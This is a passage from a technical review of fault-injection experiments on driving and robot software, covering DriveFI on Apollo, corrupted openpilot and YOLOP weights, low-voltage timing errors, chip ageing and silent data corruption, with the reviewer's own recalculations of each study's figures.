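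Some of these scenes were frames in which the system first registered a pedestrian as an object to track. In these, the network selected faults that removed or misclassified the pedestrian. Later in the encounter, the tracker could have filled the gap from earlier detections, but at first sight it had none. Other critical scenes came when the car started to brake for the pedestrian. There the network selected faults that made the car accelerate, for instance by corrupting the controller's output.

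In the third scenario, the car was also vulnerable in bends. Apollo tends to follow the vehicle ahead when lane markings disappear, so a missing marking does little harm in traffic. If the markings disappear in a bend with no vehicle ahead, the car has nothing to follow. For these bends, the network selected faults that removed the lane or changed the steering.

Of the 561 critical faults, 24 percent were in the throttle value, 18 percent in the controller's input and 15 percent in the obstacle class after sensor fusion. The network never selected 56 percent of the fault types, including changes to the obstacle class from the camera alone. This is consistent with the view that lidar data can compensate for a camera error that occurs before fusion, but not for an error that occurs after it.

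Of the 460 hazards, 95 percent were pedestrian accidents and the rest were lane departures. In the third scenario, the median closest distance to an obstacle fell from 11.19 m without faults to 0.32 m with a selected fault. Since any distance under a metre counts as a hazard, some of the accidents may have been near misses.

A drop of almost 11 m is surprisingly large for a single wrong frame. Even at 33.5 m/s, a car travels only 4.5 m in 133 milliseconds, and these were city scenarios. The effect must have outlasted the frame, perhaps through the tracker, the stored speed plan or the controller's running sum, or perhaps because the wrong value stayed in use for longer than intended. The paper includes no step-by-step trace of these runs, so we can't tell which explanation is right.

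### From no hazards to 82 percent

The two experiments differ in timing and almost everything else, so timing alone may not explain why 2,400 random faults were harmless while selected faults caused 460 hazards. The random faults flipped bits in one processor instruction while DriveAV drove on highways, and most had no effect on the commands. The selected faults replaced a module's output with an extreme value while Apollo drove in towns with pedestrians.

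A fairer comparison uses only the 41 fault types and the three Apollo scenarios. There are 3 × 98,400 = 295,200 combinations of frame and fault type, and the numbers in the paper show how much each choice contributes:

| How the fault is chosen | Possible faults | Confirmed hazards | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any frame, any fault type | 295,200 | 460 | 0.16% |
| Critical scene, any fault type | 2,788 | 460 | 16% |
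| Critical scene, fault type chosen by the network | 561 | 460 | 82% |

Choosing the moment raises the share of hazards about a hundredfold, and choosing the fault type raises it another fivefold. The first two percentages are minimums, because the researchers did not simulate every fault that the network passed over. The calculation also defines critical scenes by the faults that the network found in them. A direct test would inject the same fault at critical and ordinary moments. *Spatiotemporal-Aware Bit-Flip Injection on DNN-based Advanced Driver Assistance Systems* (Zhao, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) reports such a comparison for corrupted weights in openpilot, with more hazards when the driving situation triggered the fault.

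At a rate of 0.16 percent, it takes about 640 random single faults on average to produce one hazard. Jha and colleagues ran about 5,000 random experiments, about 2,600 of them outside the processor tests. Roughly half of the series in that remainder used single faults, and half used Apollo. If the runs were spread evenly across the series, about 650 tested single faults in Apollo. The expected number of hazards was then about one, and the chance of seeing none was more than a third. The lack of hazards therefore doesn't show that Apollo can withstand any single fault at a random time.

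The processor tests were even less likely to find a hazard. If 1.9 percent of faults change a command, 68 of 7,200 frames are critical, and a changed command in a critical scene leads to a hazard 16 percent of the time, then the chance of a hazard is about 1 in 34,000 per injected fault. This estimate is rough because it mixes results from two driving systems and treats every changed command as an extreme one. It suggests that random testing would need tens of thousands of runs to find its first hazard, or about four months of simulation at five minutes per run.

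The 82 percent therefore measures how well the network predicts hazards, and is little guide to the risk on the road. Estimating that risk would also require the rate of natural faults, the chance that one forces an output to an extreme value, and the share of ordinary driving that consists of critical moments. Three short scenarios aren't enough to estimate that share. A drive through a crowded town centre may contain many more critical moments per minute than these scenarios do, and a night drive on an empty motorway may contain hardly any.

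The paper also overstates the time saved. It reports that the search is 3,690 times faster, based on four hours of prediction against 615 days of simulation. But the 615 days cover one scenario, while the 561 faults come from three, and simulating those faults took another 54 hours. With both corrections, the search is about 760 times faster (58 hours against 1,845 days), before counting the runs needed to train the network. That is still a large saving, and it makes a search practical that would otherwise take five years.

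### Later closed-loop tests

More recent experiments produced failures with far fewer faults. In *ADDT*, Yu, Yuan and colleagues (2025) ran driving software on an NVIDIA Jetson, a small computer for robots and vehicles, and connected it to a simulator. They flipped bits in the Jetson's registers during three manoeuvres. The car completed 90.67 percent of sharp turns with one fault in the control module and 66.90 percent with five.

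If each fault independently had a 9.33 percent chance of ending the run, the car would survive five faults 0.9067⁵ = 61 percent of the time. The measured survival rate is slightly higher, so there is no sign that the faults made one another worse. Ordinary driving mistakes don't explain the failures, because the same system completed every sharp turn in a test that dropped 1 percent of camera frames.

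The main difference from DriveFI's random test is probably where the faults were injected. Yu and colleagues targeted the control module, while DriveFI chose from all the instructions on the graphics processor, and perception accounts for most of the processor's work. The driving system on the Jetson was also simpler. *FaultGene* describes it as using cameras without lidar, so it had no second type of sensor to correct a missed object. In one overtaking run, the car failed to detect the vehicle ahead for three frames, or 0.3 seconds at the system's 10 frames a second, and then crashed.

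Measurements in *VAP* (Wan, Gan and colleagues, 2024) help explain why errors in control code are both dangerous and rare. In Autoware, errors in three modules near the end of the pipeline changed the final command in 20.3, 70.8 and 80.2 percent of cases. But each module runs for less than 0.1 milliseconds per cycle, compared with 42.2 milliseconds for the camera-based detector. If faults occur at a constant rate while code is running, they hit the detector more than 400 times as often as any one of the three modules. The detector would then cause as many wrong commands as the most sensitive module even if only 0.2 percent of its errors changed the final command. A wrong command is not necessarily hazardous, and these rates do not account for traffic.

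The manoeuvre made a large difference in the later tests. *FaultGene* compares its automatically generated tests with the earlier results from the same bench. When 10 percent of camera frames went missing, the car still completed 94 percent of runs behind another vehicle and 89 percent of sharp turns, but only 55 percent of overtaking runs. The effect of bit flips also depended on the manoeuvre. Overtaking was especially sensitive to planning errors, because the car has to decide in time. Sharp turns were especially sensitive to control errors, because a wrong steering command soon takes the car off its path. Following another vehicle was the most stable.

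The two studies share researchers and a test bench, so their agreement is not an independent replication. They also compare whole manoeuvres without searching for the critical frames within each one. An overtaking car may be vulnerable for only a few frames as it pulls out, much as DriveFI's critical scenes took up nine seconds of a 16-minute drive.

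## When corrupted weights take effect: OpenPilot in simulation

In DriveFI's tests on Apollo, a single wrong frame caused a hazard only if it fell in a critical scene. A corrupted weight stays in memory, like the lasting errors in the Neural Compute Stick 2, so the corruption can start while the car is on an empty stretch of road and still be there when a car ahead brakes. Its timing may therefore matter less than the timing of a brief error.

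Zhao and colleagues tested this on openpilot in a simulator, using a method they call STAFI (SpatioTemporal-Aware Fault Injection). They corrupted two bits in the weights of openpilot's driving network and varied when the corruption began. The corruption then lasted for the rest of the run, so the experiment doesn't show how an error's duration affects the outcome.

The paper was withdrawn on 20 April 2026 because of reported inconsistencies in the fault-injection protocol and the temporal analysis. Both problems directly affect the comparison of starting times, so the results are provisional at best. The paper still shows how an experiment can separate the effect of a fault's timing from that of its location.

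### Two flipped bits

Openpilot's network, Supercombo, receives camera images and outputs lane lines, the position of the car ahead and a planned path. *Strategic Resilience Evaluation of Neural Networks within Autonomous Vehicle Software*, an earlier study of the same network by Schmedding, Schowitz and colleagues, reports 5.8 million weights of 32 bits each. There are therefore about 2.9 billion ways to flip two bits in a single weight. Supercombo also receives a "recurrent state", a set of numbers that it produced in the previous cycle. A corrupted weight can distort this state too, so reloading the weights might not immediately restore the correct output.

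Zhao and colleagues chose two-bit errors because common error-correcting memory can detect two flips in the same block but not correct them. If the flips are in different blocks, the memory corrects both. The results therefore apply to a computer that lacks such memory or keeps running after detecting an error it cannot correct.

The researchers compared four ways of choosing the bits:

- Random: two bits from anywhere in the network.
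- Top 50: two bits from the 50 weights that most affect the accuracy of the predicted path.
- Top 20: the same, but from the 20 most influential weights.
- Most damaging: the bits that push the predicted path furthest in a chosen direction, such as forward or to the left, according to an automated search.

In the first three groups, only sign bits were flipped, which turns a weight of 0.5 into −0.5. The search could also choose exponent bits, which can change a weight far more. The search therefore had an advantage in choosing both the weight and the bit, and the comparison doesn't separate the two effects.

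### Rules for choosing the moment

With random onset, the corruption began at a random time between 20 and 40 seconds into a 60-second run. With context-based onset, it began when the driving situation met one of these rules:

- For errors that make the car accelerate: the headway time is short and the car is faster than the one ahead.
- For errors that make the car steer left or right: the car is close to the lane edge on that side and its speed is above a threshold.

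Headway time is the distance to the car ahead divided by the following car's speed. A car travelling at 35 mph (15.6 m/s), 50 m behind another, has a headway time of 3.2 seconds. If the car ahead is travelling at 20 mph, the gap shrinks by 6.7 m every second. Headway time falls to 2.5 seconds, the paper's example limit, after about 1.6 seconds, when the gap is 39 m.

The rules come from Systems-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA), a method of hazard analysis that works backwards from accidents. The analyst first lists the accidents to avoid, such as hitting the car ahead, and then the hazardous states that can lead to them, such as following too closely. The analyst then identifies the situations in which each control action would produce such a state. For example, accelerating is safe on an empty road but unsafe when the car is already close to the one ahead and gaining on it.

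*Strategic Safety-Critical Attacks Against an Advanced Driver Assistance System* (Zhou, Schmedding and colleagues, 2022) derives rules of this kind for openpilot. Their limits were 2 to 3 seconds of headway, or 10 cm from the lane edge at a speed above a threshold of 20 to 35 mph. Unlike DriveFI's Bayesian network, the rules need no training data from random fault injections, and they apply to any driving assistant with the same functions. They identify when a wrong command would be dangerous, but can't predict whether a corrupted network will produce one at that moment.

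In at least one case, the starting time of a short error clearly affected whether it led to a hazard. Zhou and colleagues overwrote openpilot's commands for up to 2.5 seconds to imitate an attack. In their plot for false acceleration, no error that started before about 24 seconds led to a hazard, and later errors had to last at least 1.5 seconds to cause one. A persistent error that started at 10 seconds, by contrast, would still be active at 24 seconds.

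Across all the types of wrong command, however, the rules alone did not increase hazards. When errors lasted a random time between 0.5 and 2.5 seconds, 26.9 percent of runs with context-based onset led to a hazard, compared with 39.8 percent with random onset. The accident rates were almost equal, at about 23 percent. Zhou and colleagues' full method caused hazards in 83.4 percent of runs, but it also adapted the duration and the wrong values to the situation. Their study is therefore weak support for the idea that the rules pick the worst moment for every kind of error.

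### How much the timing added

Each STAFI run started with the car travelling at 35 mph, 50 m behind another vehicle. The four scenarios were a curved lane, slowing to 20 mph at an intersection, a full stop for an obstacle, and another vehicle cutting in. Each scenario was run 20 times with each of five directions of error, which gave 400 runs for the most damaging bits. In the table, the time to hazard is counted from the start of the corruption.

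| Bits | Onset | Following too closely | Leaving the lane | Collision | Mean time to hazard |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No fault | – | 0% | 1% | 0% | – |
| Random | Random | 0.5% | 1% | 0% | 13.91 s |
| Random | Context | 0.5% | 1% | 0% | 6.40 s |
| Top 50 | Random | 0% | 1% | 0% | 17.74 s |
| Top 50 | Context | 0% | 1% | 0% | 10.71 s |
| Top 20 | Random | 3% | 1% | 3% | 12.76 s |
| Top 20 | Context | 1.5% | 1% | 1.5% | 6.64 s |
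| Most damaging | Random | 31% | 68% | 80.5% | 6.50 s |
| Most damaging | Context | 42.25% | 76% | 85.5% | 3.64 s |

With the most damaging bits, context-based onset increased both kinds of hazard. Collisions rose from 80.5 to 85.5 percent, about the largest increase that chance could plausibly produce in 400 runs. The runs also repeat only 20 combinations of scenario and error direction, so they provide less information than 400 independent faults would.

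The shorter time to hazard is harder to interpret. The rules delay the corruption until the car is near a hazard, so the measured time starts later. With random bits, the mean time fell from 13.91 to 6.40 seconds although the hazard rates did not change. The drop from 6.50 to 3.64 seconds may have the same cause, at least in part. The shorter time would still matter for detection, because a safety mechanism has less time to act if the corruption begins when the car is near a hazard.

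Zhao and colleagues report that STAFI found 29.56 times as many "hazard-level critical faults" as the best baseline. The figure matches the ratio of the summed hazard rates:

| Bits and onset | Following too closely + leaving the lane | Relative to baseline |
|---|---|---|
| Top 20, random onset | 3 + 1 = 4 | 1 |
| Most damaging, random onset | 31 + 68 = 99 | 24.75 |
| Most damaging, context-based onset | 42.25 + 76 = 118.25 | 29.56 |

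Choosing which bits to corrupt accounts for a factor of 24.75, and timing multiplies that by only about 1.2. In DriveFI's simulations, restricting single-frame faults to critical scenes raised the share of hazards about a hundredfold. Persistence could plausibly cause a large gap between these two timing effects, because a persistent error that starts too early is still present at the dangerous moment. But the two experiments differ in too many other ways to isolate its effect.

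The factor of 29.56 is also sensitive to how hazards are counted. The sums exceed 100 percent because a run that produced both hazards counts twice. One of the baseline's four percentage points comes from the car leaving its lane without any fault, and subtracting that point from each sum would raise the factor to 39.

For the top 20 weights, context-based onset reduced the rate of following too closely from 3 to 1.5 percent and made no difference to lane departures. This contradicts the paper's claim that context-based onset consistently increased hazard and accident rates across all methods. If these rows also cover 400 runs each, the change is from 12 runs to 6, which could easily be due to chance. For the other two baselines, hazard rates were the same with both kinds of onset.

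The comparison may understate the effect of timing. Zhao and colleagues drew the random times from a 20-second window in which the car was moving fast and the gap to the car ahead had shrunk, so even the random onsets came at risky times. A wider window would include onsets that come after the danger has passed. It would also include earlier onsets, but those might make little difference because the corruption would last into the risky period.

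The effect may also be small because the lane-edge rule is easy to satisfy. Zhou and colleagues tested the same versions of openpilot and the simulator and found that the car crossed a lane line about once every two seconds without any fault. If it wandered as much in the STAFI scenarios, a fault injected at a random time would usually start within seconds of a moment that met the rule.

### Steering errors and a newer openpilot

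The direction of the error made a larger difference than its onset. These are the results for the most damaging bits with context-based onset, from 80 runs per row:

| Intended error | Following too closely | Leaving the lane | Forward collision | Side collision | Mean time to hazard |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accelerate | 60% | 32.5% | 43.75% | 0% | 4.68 s |
| Steer left | 33.75% | 85% | 12.5% | 85% | 2.17 s |
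| Steer right | 15% | 100% | 0% | 87.5% | 1.32 s |
| Accelerate and steer left | 50% | 87.5% | 41.25% | 57.5% | 6.95 s |
| Accelerate and steer right | 52.5% | 75% | 25% | 75% | 3.52 s |

Openpilot requires a driver who is ready to take over, but Zhao and colleagues describe no simulated driver. Zhou and colleagues included one who took 2.5 seconds to react. When the wrong values were fixed, this driver prevented 83.3 percent of the hazards from false acceleration but none of those from false steering. The steering hazards developed in less than 1.7 seconds on average. But in two-thirds of the acceleration runs, the driver's response created a new hazard, for instance by stopping the car in the middle of the lane.

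An emergency brake could also reduce collisions. *Safety Interventions against Adversarial Patches in an Open-Source Driver Assistance System* (2025) describes openpilot tests in which altered images misled the perception system. Interventions prevented between 19 and 100 percent of accidents, depending on the attack and the safeguards, and an emergency brake with its own source of data did best. Such a brake does not rely on Supercombo, so a corrupted weight there would not disable it, but the brake would do little for a car steering out of its lane.

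Zhao and colleagues also tested openpilot 0.10.3, which has a redesigned network and stores each weight in 16 bits instead of 32. They used only acceleration errors, in two scenarios with 20 runs each. The car followed too closely in 35 percent of runs, left its lane in 50 percent and hit the car ahead in 27.5 percent, so the search for damaging bits still worked on the new network. All the faults had context-based onset, so this test provides no evidence about timing.

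### Corrupted from the first image

Schmedding and colleagues flipped two bits in one weight and tested openpilot on a curved road in cloudy weather. They loaded the corrupted network at the start of each run, so the fault always began at the same point.

| Choice of weight | Following too closely | Leaving the lane | Accident | Control returned to driver |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No fault | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
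| Random | 2.0% | 0.6% | 0.1% | 21.4% |
| Top 500 | 3.3% | 8.8% | 0.3% | 21.0% |
| Top 50 | 7.9% | 16.3% | 0.5% | 18.3% |

Accidents were rare because openpilot's checks often returned control to the driver. The most common alert meant that the planner had found no feasible solution for steering or speed. It appeared in 19.8 percent of runs with errors in random weights, but in only 4.0 percent of runs with errors in the top 50. Errors in influential weights therefore tended to produce paths that were wrong but still looked possible, which this kind of check does not catch.

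Every error was present from the start of the run, but the hazards appeared at very different times. With random weights, they typically appeared between 5 and 10 seconds into the run. With the top 500 and top 50 weights, none appeared before 15 seconds, and the number of hazards rose more steeply towards 50 seconds. An error can therefore be present for most of a minute before it causes a hazard. The delay presumably depends on when the car reaches a bend or catches up with another vehicle, but the study did not test this.

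The same study includes Learning by Cheating, a research driving system without safety checks. Its hazards usually occurred one to two seconds into the run, and all of them led to accidents. The accident rate was 5.9 percent when randomly chosen weights were corrupted and 14 percent when the top 50 were. Clipping activations to their range in fault-free runs eliminated the accidents for two corrupted networks with errors in layers 10 and 30. It helped little with errors in the last layers, because no later layers remained to correct the clipped value.

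These results also cast doubt on the baselines in STAFI. Schmedding and colleagues found hazard rates of 7.9 and 16.3 percent for the top 50 weights, while STAFI reported 0 and 1 percent using what should be much the same method. The scenarios differed, and so did the bits flipped, since STAFI's baselines flipped only sign bits. In tests on Learning by Cheating, Schmedding and colleagues found that flipping a single exponent bit caused more hazards than any other type of fault they tried. With their top-50 rates as the baseline, STAFI's factor would be 118.25 / 24.2, or about 5, instead of 29.56.

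### Lane centring and emergency lane keeping

*Early Reliability Assessment of AI-based Automotive Systems* (Hegde, Selvaraj and colleagues, 2026) tests corrupted weights in YOLOP, a network that finds lane lines in camera images. Its method, TIARA, places one error in the network before each simulation starts and leaves it there. TIARA varies the road and the weather, but not when the error starts or how long it lasts.

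In the first of TIARA's two steps, the researchers flipped the most significant bit of each of the network's 7.94 million weights, one at a time, and measured how far the detected lane centre moved in three still images per scenario. In the usual floating-point format, the most significant bit is the sign. If that is the bit they flipped, the test left out the exponent flips that can do the most damage.

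The second step was to take the 1,000 worst errors for each scenario and let the car drive with them for 23 seconds. The nine scenarios combined three road situations (a straight road, a winding road and a road where another vehicle changes lanes) with daylight, night and rain. In the lane-centring test, the car travelled at only 12 km/h, or 17 cm per frame at 20 frames a second, so the controller had many chances to correct the car's course.

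Errors led to two lane changes in daylight, three at night and nine in rain. Hegde and colleagues put the share of critical faults at 0.2 to 0.9 percent, which corresponds to two and nine cases in 1,000 runs. But each weather condition included three roads, for a total of 3,000 runs. If the counts include all of them, the share is 0.07 to 0.3 percent. Both ranges describe only the worst errors from the first step, so the share among all possible weight errors would be much smaller.

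In one trace, an error that was present from the start took effect late. The detected lane centre jumped 6.75 seconds into the run, so a five-second test would have missed it. The controller responded to the jump with a steering angle 45 times the fault-free value. The car's deviation from the lane centre peaked at 9.15 seconds, at about 15 times its normal size, and the controller then corrected most of it.

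The effect of the errors on steering depended strongly on the driving scenario. On a straight road in daylight, 0.5 percent of the selected errors raised the maximum steering-wheel angle to more than 1.5 times the fault-free maximum. At night, with another vehicle changing lanes, 70.2 percent did. This measure exaggerates some differences between scenarios. The fault-free car hardly steered in the lane-change scenario, so the threshold there was only about 4 degrees at night, compared with 95 degrees on the winding road. However, the low threshold doesn't explain most of the effect, because about 60 percent of errors in the night-time lane-change scenario produced angles above 86 degrees.

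The emergency lane-keeping test shows the role of timing more clearly. This function steers only when the car comes within 0.5 m of a lane boundary. The simulated car travelled at 60 km/h and drifted sideways at 0.3 m/s, which triggered the function after six seconds. That left about 1.7 seconds (0.5 m ÷ 0.3 m/s) before the car would cross the line. Two of the high-impact errors produced a lane position so wrong that the function failed to keep the car in its lane, while none of the low-impact errors did.

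Before the function steered, a wrong lane position could do harm only by triggering it at the wrong time. A transient error that ended after three seconds would probably not have affected the car's path, but one that covered the 1.7 seconds could have been as harmful as a permanent error. Adding errors of limited length to this test would show how many wrong frames the function can tolerate.

Hegde and colleagues checked the lane-centring simulations by running YOLOP on an NVIDIA Jetson computer and the controller on a separate real-time machine, while a simulator supplied the road, the car and the camera images. They repeated ten errors from the first step, five with high impact and five with low impact, on the three daylight roads. The hardware set-up and the original simulations each produced two lane changes with the high-impact errors and none with the low-impact ones. The average steering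 angle for the high-impact errors was 0.63 radians on the hardware and 0.53 radians in the original simulations.

The agreement suggests that the simulation captured the effect of these errors on the car reasonably well, but ten errors are too few to confirm the failure rates. Because the researchers again put the errors into the network's weights through software, the check doesn't show how often a real disturbance would corrupt the Jetson's memory in this way, or when during the drive it would happen.

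## Errors that come and go: robots at low voltage and ageing chips

Reloading a network replaces a corrupted weight, but it can't repair a circuit that is slightly too slow. This marginal timing is a common cause of intermittent faults. In a vehicle, it can cause errors in several frames close together and then none for hours.

### Missing the clock edge

At the start of each clock cycle, registers release their values into a block of logic gates. At the next clock edge, other registers store the block's outputs. If the cycle lasts 2 nanoseconds and the slowest path through the gates takes 1.9, a 6 percent slowdown makes that path miss the edge, and the registers store an unfinished result.

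Whether a timing error occurs depends on the data. Suppose a simple adder adds 1 to 127, which is 01111111 in binary. The carry has to pass through every lower bit before the top bit changes and the result becomes 10000000, or 128. If the clock edge comes just before the carry reaches the top bit, the register stores 0. Adding 1 to 126 produces no carry, so the same slow adder gives the correct result.

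Sarmadi, Surabhi and colleagues (2026), in *Long-Term and Short-Term Transistor Aging in Deep Neural Networks*, give a simplified formula for a transistor's delay:

delay ∝ 1 / (μ · (V_dd − V_th))

V_dd is the supply voltage, V_th is the threshold voltage at which the transistor switches on, and μ describes how easily charge moves through it. Ageing raises V_th and lowers μ. Heat usually lowers μ too, and it speeds up ageing. With a threshold of 0.3 V, reducing the supply from 0.8 to 0.6 V increases the circuit's delay by 67 percent. In a circuit that Sarmadi and colleagues simulated, the shortest safe clock period grew by a similar 65 percent, from 0.185 to 0.305 nanoseconds.

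Heavy computation also changes these conditions by heating the chip and lowering the local voltage. The errors recur in the same place because the slow path is in a fixed location on the chip.

When a circuit misses a clock edge, the calculation continues at its normal pace with a wrong number in it, so the robot's action arrives on time but may be the wrong one. In one robot computer described below, a clock cycle lasts 2 nanoseconds, the network that chooses actions takes 0.94 milliseconds to run, and the robot needs 30 actions a second. The next section covers actions that arrive late.

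### A planner and a controller at low voltage

Engineers sometimes accept such errors to save energy. Energy per operation is roughly proportional to the square of the voltage, so lowering the voltage from 0.9 to 0.75 V saves about 31 percent. In *CREATE*, Xie, Wan and colleagues (2026) tested how far the voltage could fall before a robot's tasks failed.

Most of the tests were closed-loop, but they ran in a video game, Minecraft, using the software agent JARVIS-1. Its planner, a language model with 7.9 billion parameters, divides a goal such as making a stone pickaxe into subtasks. Its controller, with 61 million parameters, chooses the next action from the current image. A goal usually takes 5 to 20 subtasks of hundreds of steps each, and a run fails if it exceeds 12,000 steps.

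To model the errors, Xie and colleagues designed a systolic array and used circuit simulation to calculate how often each output bit would miss the clock edge at each voltage. The high bits failed most often because they depend on the longest carry chains. The team then flipped random bits in the results of the networks' matrix multiplications, using either the same error rate for every bit or the rates from the circuit simulation. They assumed that error-correcting codes protect the memory, where low voltage can also flip bits.

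When every bit was equally likely to flip, the planner's success rate collapsed at about one flipped bit in 50 million. The controller's success rate didn't fall noticeably until about one in 10,000, an error rate about 5,000 times as high. Xie and colleagues attribute this difference partly to how often each network runs. A bad plan misdirects hundreds of steps, whereas the controller gets a new image at every step and can correct a bad action.

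They also found a cause inside the language model, where a few activations are normally much larger than the rest and the normalization layers rescale all values by statistics that a single error can distort. In one example, an error moved the mean from 5.36 to 9.93. Normalization therefore spread large errors here, whereas it weakened them in the image classifiers that Li and colleagues tested. The planner also performs about 50 times as many operations per run, so it probably has many more errors at the same bit error rate. The experiment doesn't separate these explanations.

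Two protections helped. The first is a circuit that sets any result outside the normal range to zero. With one bit in 100,000 flipped, it raised the planner's success rate from 0 to 85 percent for a wooden pickaxe and 83 percent for a stone one. The second rewrites the planner's weights to spread large activations over many values without changing the network's normal output. At 0.75 V, the unprotected agent failed almost every time across eight tasks. The first protection restored 71 percent of the error-free success rate on average, and both together restored 97 percent.

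### A different voltage for different steps

The controller tolerated errors better in some steps of a subtask than in others. Errors mostly changed the agent's route while it was looking for a tree, but they could stop it from finishing once it was chopping, because the blows have to land on the same block. This comparison is qualitative and covers one subtask. Tolerance also varied between subtasks. Success at mining logs or stone dropped abruptly above a rate of one flipped bit in 10,000, while success at collecting chicken or wool declined gradually.

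To decide when a low voltage is safe, Xie and colleagues use the entropy of the controller's choice:

H = −Σ p_i · log p_i

Here p_i is the probability the controller gives to action i. With four equally likely actions and base-2 logarithms, H is 2. If one action has a probability of 97 percent and the other three have 1 percent each, H is 0.24. Low entropy means the controller strongly favours one action, which Xie and colleagues take as a sign that the step is critical.

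A small extra network, which always runs at full voltage, uses the image and the subtask to predict what the entropy would be without errors. A regulator then sets the controller's voltage between 0.6 and 0.9 V, with higher voltages for lower entropy. It adjusts the voltage every five steps, or six times a second at 30 steps a second.

Compared with a constant voltage, varying the voltage reduced the effective voltage (the constant voltage that would use the same energy) by 7.3 percent without lowering the success rate. When the regulator updated only every 10 or 20 steps, success rates fell, presumably because a voltage chosen for searching was still in use when chopping began. Both results support the idea that error tolerance changes within a subtask.

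With all the techniques combined, the agent used an average of 40.6 percent less energy for computation, with no reported drop in success rate. Xie and colleagues estimate that a robot's battery would last 15 to 30 percent longer. The energy figures come from simulations of the chip's layout, not from a manufactured chip. Each result is based on at least 100 trials. For 100 trials at a 90 percent success rate, the margin of error is about 6 percentage points, so a small drop could have gone unnoticed.

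The researchers also applied the protections to four robot-control models in simulated tasks such as opening a drawer. The protections saved 50.7 percent of computing energy for the planners and 39.3 percent for the controllers. The researchers tested planners and controllers separately, so these results do not show how errors in one would affect the other.

The entropy rule could be dangerous in a car. If a driving network gives braking and swerving equally high scores, its entropy is high, and the rule would lower the voltage just when a mistake could cause a crash. Xie and colleagues did not test the rule on driving. A vehicle would need a measure of danger, such as DriveFI's safety potential, as well as of the network's confidence.

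### Ageing over years and over hours

Electrical stress gradually creates defects in a transistor that raise its threshold voltage. Sarmadi and colleagues put the rise at about 50 millivolts after ten years. They distinguish this long-term ageing from short-term ageing, which appears when a chip that has run at high voltage switches to a lower one. At the lower voltage, the same rise in threshold slows the circuit more, and errors can appear within hours. According to the formula above, a rise of 25 millivolts slows the circuit by 5 percent at 0.8 V and by 9 percent at 0.6 V.

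Sarmadi and colleagues simulated every logic gate of a four-layer network that recognizes handwritten digits, and tested it on 500 images. Their ageing level is the share of time that the transistors spend under stress, not the share of the chip's life that has passed. At 0.8 V, accuracy fell by 30 percent at an ageing level of 30 percent, and by up to 70 percent at a level of 35 percent. At 0.6 V, it had already fallen by 55 percent at a level of 20 percent. They attribute the sudden drop to errors that accumulate from layer to layer.

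These figures describe a circuit with no safety margin, because the clock ran as fast as the new circuit allowed. At 0.8 V, lengthening the clock period by 2.7 percent kept accuracy stable almost to the worst ageing level. That margin is smaller than the formula suggests, perhaps because the test images seldom used the slowest paths. The study therefore shows how abruptly a network can fail once its margin is gone, but not how soon that would happen in a commercial chip. Each simulation also held the voltage and ageing level constant, so the results do not show how long errors would last after a voltage drop.

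Adding noise to the network's intermediate values during training made it more tolerant of hardware errors. At 0.8 V and an ageing level of 45 percent, accuracy improved by about 52 percent.

Short-term ageing could also affect CREATE's savings. Its regulator repeatedly moves the chip between high and low voltages, but its error rates depend only on the present voltage, not on earlier stress.

### Chips that fail only sometimes

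Data-centre operators have the best evidence on intermittent faults in real hardware, because they run enough chips to find the rare bad ones. Mitra, Banerjee and colleagues (2025), in *Silent Data Corruption by 10× Test Escapes Threatens Reliable Computing*, estimate that about 1 in 1,000 chips in Google's fleet silently corrupts data because of manufacturing defects that factory tests missed. In system tests, known bad processors produced a median of one wrong output every 51 days (820,000 per billion hours). The rate for machine-learning accelerators was similar.

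If one chip in a thousand has a rate of 820,000 FIT, the average over all chips is 820 FIT, or 82 times the limit for the strictest automotive safety level. The comparison is rough, because it uses a median where it should use a mean, and because the automotive limit applies to the rate that remains after a chip's safeguards have taken effect.

A defective chip does not fail every time it runs the same program. In *Safeguarding LLM Training at Scale*, Lei, Zheng and colleagues (2026) trained a small language model 50 times with identical settings on a faulty graphics processor (GPU), and only one run went wrong. *ITHICA*, which examined 100 defective servers, found that the same instruction with the same inputs can give different results depending on what the processor did just before. Of the servers tested by repeating a single instruction for 100 hours, only one reproduced its error.

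Heat can also trigger these errors. Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *Understanding Silent Data Corruptions in a Large Production CPU Population*, studied 27 faulty processors from Alibaba's cloud in detail. On six, the error frequency rose exponentially with temperature. One processor failed a particular test only above 59°C, which is within its normal range. In another, a defective core gave errors only when neighbouring cores were busy and heated it. A detector in a car could likewise start to fail because an unrelated program with a heavy workload was heating the same chip.

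Some defective chips give wrong results far more often than others. In *SDCs in the Wild*, Zheng, Wang and colleagues (2026) repeated the computations that had exposed 23 defective GPUs at ByteDance. The share of repeats that gave a wrong result ranged from 100 percent to one in 100 million. If each camera frame carried the same risk, the worst GPU would corrupt every frame, and the least error-prone would corrupt about one frame in 39 days of non-stop driving at 30 frames a second. Clock speeds, temperatures and memory-error counts looked normal, so a vehicle's standard hardware alarms might not detect such a fault.

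The studies disagree about the role of wear. About 40 percent of ByteDance's cases appeared around a year after installation, and Zheng and colleagues blame gradual degradation rather than manufacturing defects. Mitra and colleagues also see chips degrade in use, but they blame defects because the degradation happens much too early to be end-of-life ageing. Both accounts would fit a weakness that was present from the start and worsened with use.

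Lei and colleagues found 18 fault incidents on 13 GPUs in 35 million GPU-hours, and all of them recurred on the same devices, after intervals from seconds to days. One GPU passed every test after a reboot, but its fault came back a month later. Google sent selected chips back to their makers, who could not reproduce the fault in 36 percent of cases. Meta (2025) uses artificial workloads outside production to make intermittent faults easier to reproduce.

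But researchers usually confirm a fault by reproducing it, so these studies are likely to miss errors that happen only once. The studies show that intermittent faults exist and recur, but not what share of all hardware errors these faults cause.

These studies also can't show how often such errors would occur in vehicles. The chips ran cloud software or trained language models in cooled buildings, whereas a car's computer is exposed to vibration, frequent restarts and wide swings in temperature. The studies also counted wrong calculations or faulty machines, not how many consecutive camera frames were wrong.

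### One percent of frames, scattered or in bursts

A model with two states shows why the number of consecutive wrong frames matters so much. Each frame is either right or wrong, and two probabilities govern what comes next:

- a is the chance that a wrong frame follows a right one.
- b is the chance that a right frame follows a wrong one.

In the long run, the share of wrong frames is a / (a + b). The average burst lasts 1 / b frames, and the chance that a burst lasts at least k frames is (1 − b)^(k − 1). Burst lengths follow a geometric distribution because a burst has the same chance of ending at each frame.

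Suppose 1 percent of frames are wrong at 30 frames a second. If errors are independent, a is 0.01 and b is 0.99. A run of at least five wrong frames occurs when a right frame is followed by five wrong ones. The probability of such a run starting at any given frame is 0.99 × 0.01⁵, or about one in 10 billion, so one would occur on average every 10.7 years of continuous driving.

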